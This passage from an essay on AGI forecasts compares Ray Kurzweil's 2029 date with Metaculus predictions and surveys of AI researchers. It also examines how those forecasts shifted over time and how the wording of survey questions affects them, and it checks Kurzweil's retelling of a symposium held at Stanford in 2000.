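| Metaculus, about 1,900 users | July 2026 | A general AI system that passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |

Kurzweil's date falls between the two Metaculus estimates. If Metaculus users are right about the harder tests, his date is more likely than not too early on a strict definition, but only by a few years.

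The Institute's experts are even more doubtful than the date of 2050 suggests. Their median estimate of the chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and 2050 is the median date only assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Differing definitions can't explain the whole gap between Metaculus and the Institute's panel. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet, though it demands high performance in every remaining occupation. The forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so those who expect AI soon may be more likely to take part. The experts may be too slow to change their minds, and the Institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Impacts survey is three years old, a long time in this field.

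The AI Futures Project expects faster progress than any of these groups of experts. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months, close to the first row of the earlier table. Naam's data count most against this kind of forecast, because such forecasts depend on task lengths continuing to grow that fast outside tests.

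### Have the experts moved towards Kurzweil?

Researchers have moved towards Kurzweil's date, but most of the shift came after 2022. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the subject since 1972 when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022). Every survey gave a combined estimate later than 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. After 2016 the estimates moved further from Kurzweil's date, mostly to between 2040 and 2070.

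In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues sent a survey to 2,652 authors from two leading conferences and received 296 usable replies. Respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060, compared with 2058 for a similar group surveyed in 2016. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was small enough to be due to chance.

At the same time, researchers moved their forecasts for some smaller milestones much earlier. In 2016 they expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Progress in language evidently impressed them, but they did not conclude that human-level AI would come sooner.

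Forecasts of human-level AI moved closer around the release of ChatGPT. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, the middle estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the estimate for the automation of all human labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on Metaculus's tests have fallen from about fifty years away to about five.

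In *The Singularity Is Nearer* Kurzweil says that the Metaculus forecast exactly matched his date by May 2022, and later came as early as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". He doesn't say which Metaculus question he means, but the dates suggest the easier one. If so, the forecast has since slipped by about two years, to August 2028. Forecasters have moved much closer to Kurzweil's date since 1999, but not steadily.

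Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for the year in which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and asked others for its chance of existing after a fixed number of years. The first wording produced timelines 57% shorter. At that ratio, a forecast of forty years under the second wording would be about seventeen years under the first.

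Individual opinions varied even more. In an informal 2018 survey of prominent AI researchers, published by Packt, 18 people gave a year and five declined. Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and the next was 2036. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200, but he had a more demanding machine in mind. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he changed the question to ask about computers or robots as intelligent *and as conscious* as people, and answered that they were well over a century away.

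### The Stanford meeting

Kurzweil's story about the Stanford conference, where he says experts expected human-level AI to take a century, varies between tellings. In the talk quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that several hundred AI experts came and that about 80% of them agreed AGI would arrive eventually. In the version he gave in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, a poll of experts produced a consensus of "hundreds of years, if ever", and 25% thought it would never happen.

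*Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, an announcement that Zero Powers (2000) copied to a mailing list, describes a free public symposium on the afternoon of Saturday 1 April 2000. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised it, and the main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, the computer scientist John Holland and Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report by someone who attended, confirms that it took place and lists four other participants, including Kevin Kelly of *Wired* and the astronomer Frank Drake.

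An audience at a free public event is not a sample of AI experts, even if many experts attended. Moravec's talk also doesn't fit well with a consensus that it would take a century. He expected his robots to need thirty or forty years to develop, and said this was "about the same time scale as the speakers have all been talking about". The audience may have been more sceptical, and Kurzweil may well have taken a show of hands, but he gave different results in his two accounts of it. The figure of a hundred years may come partly from the symposium's title, which included the year 2100. Kelly, in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, treated that date as part of the question and worked out how many human generations away it was.

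Other experts of the time were also less sceptical than the story suggests. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes a one-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the panel expected computers to equal or surpass human reasoning within fifty years, by about 2050. The panellists were enthusiasts at a university famous for AI, so they don't represent the whole field either. But Kurzweil's date was only about twenty years earlier than theirs, and Moravec's forecast of thirty to forty years would put human-level robots between 2030 and 2040.
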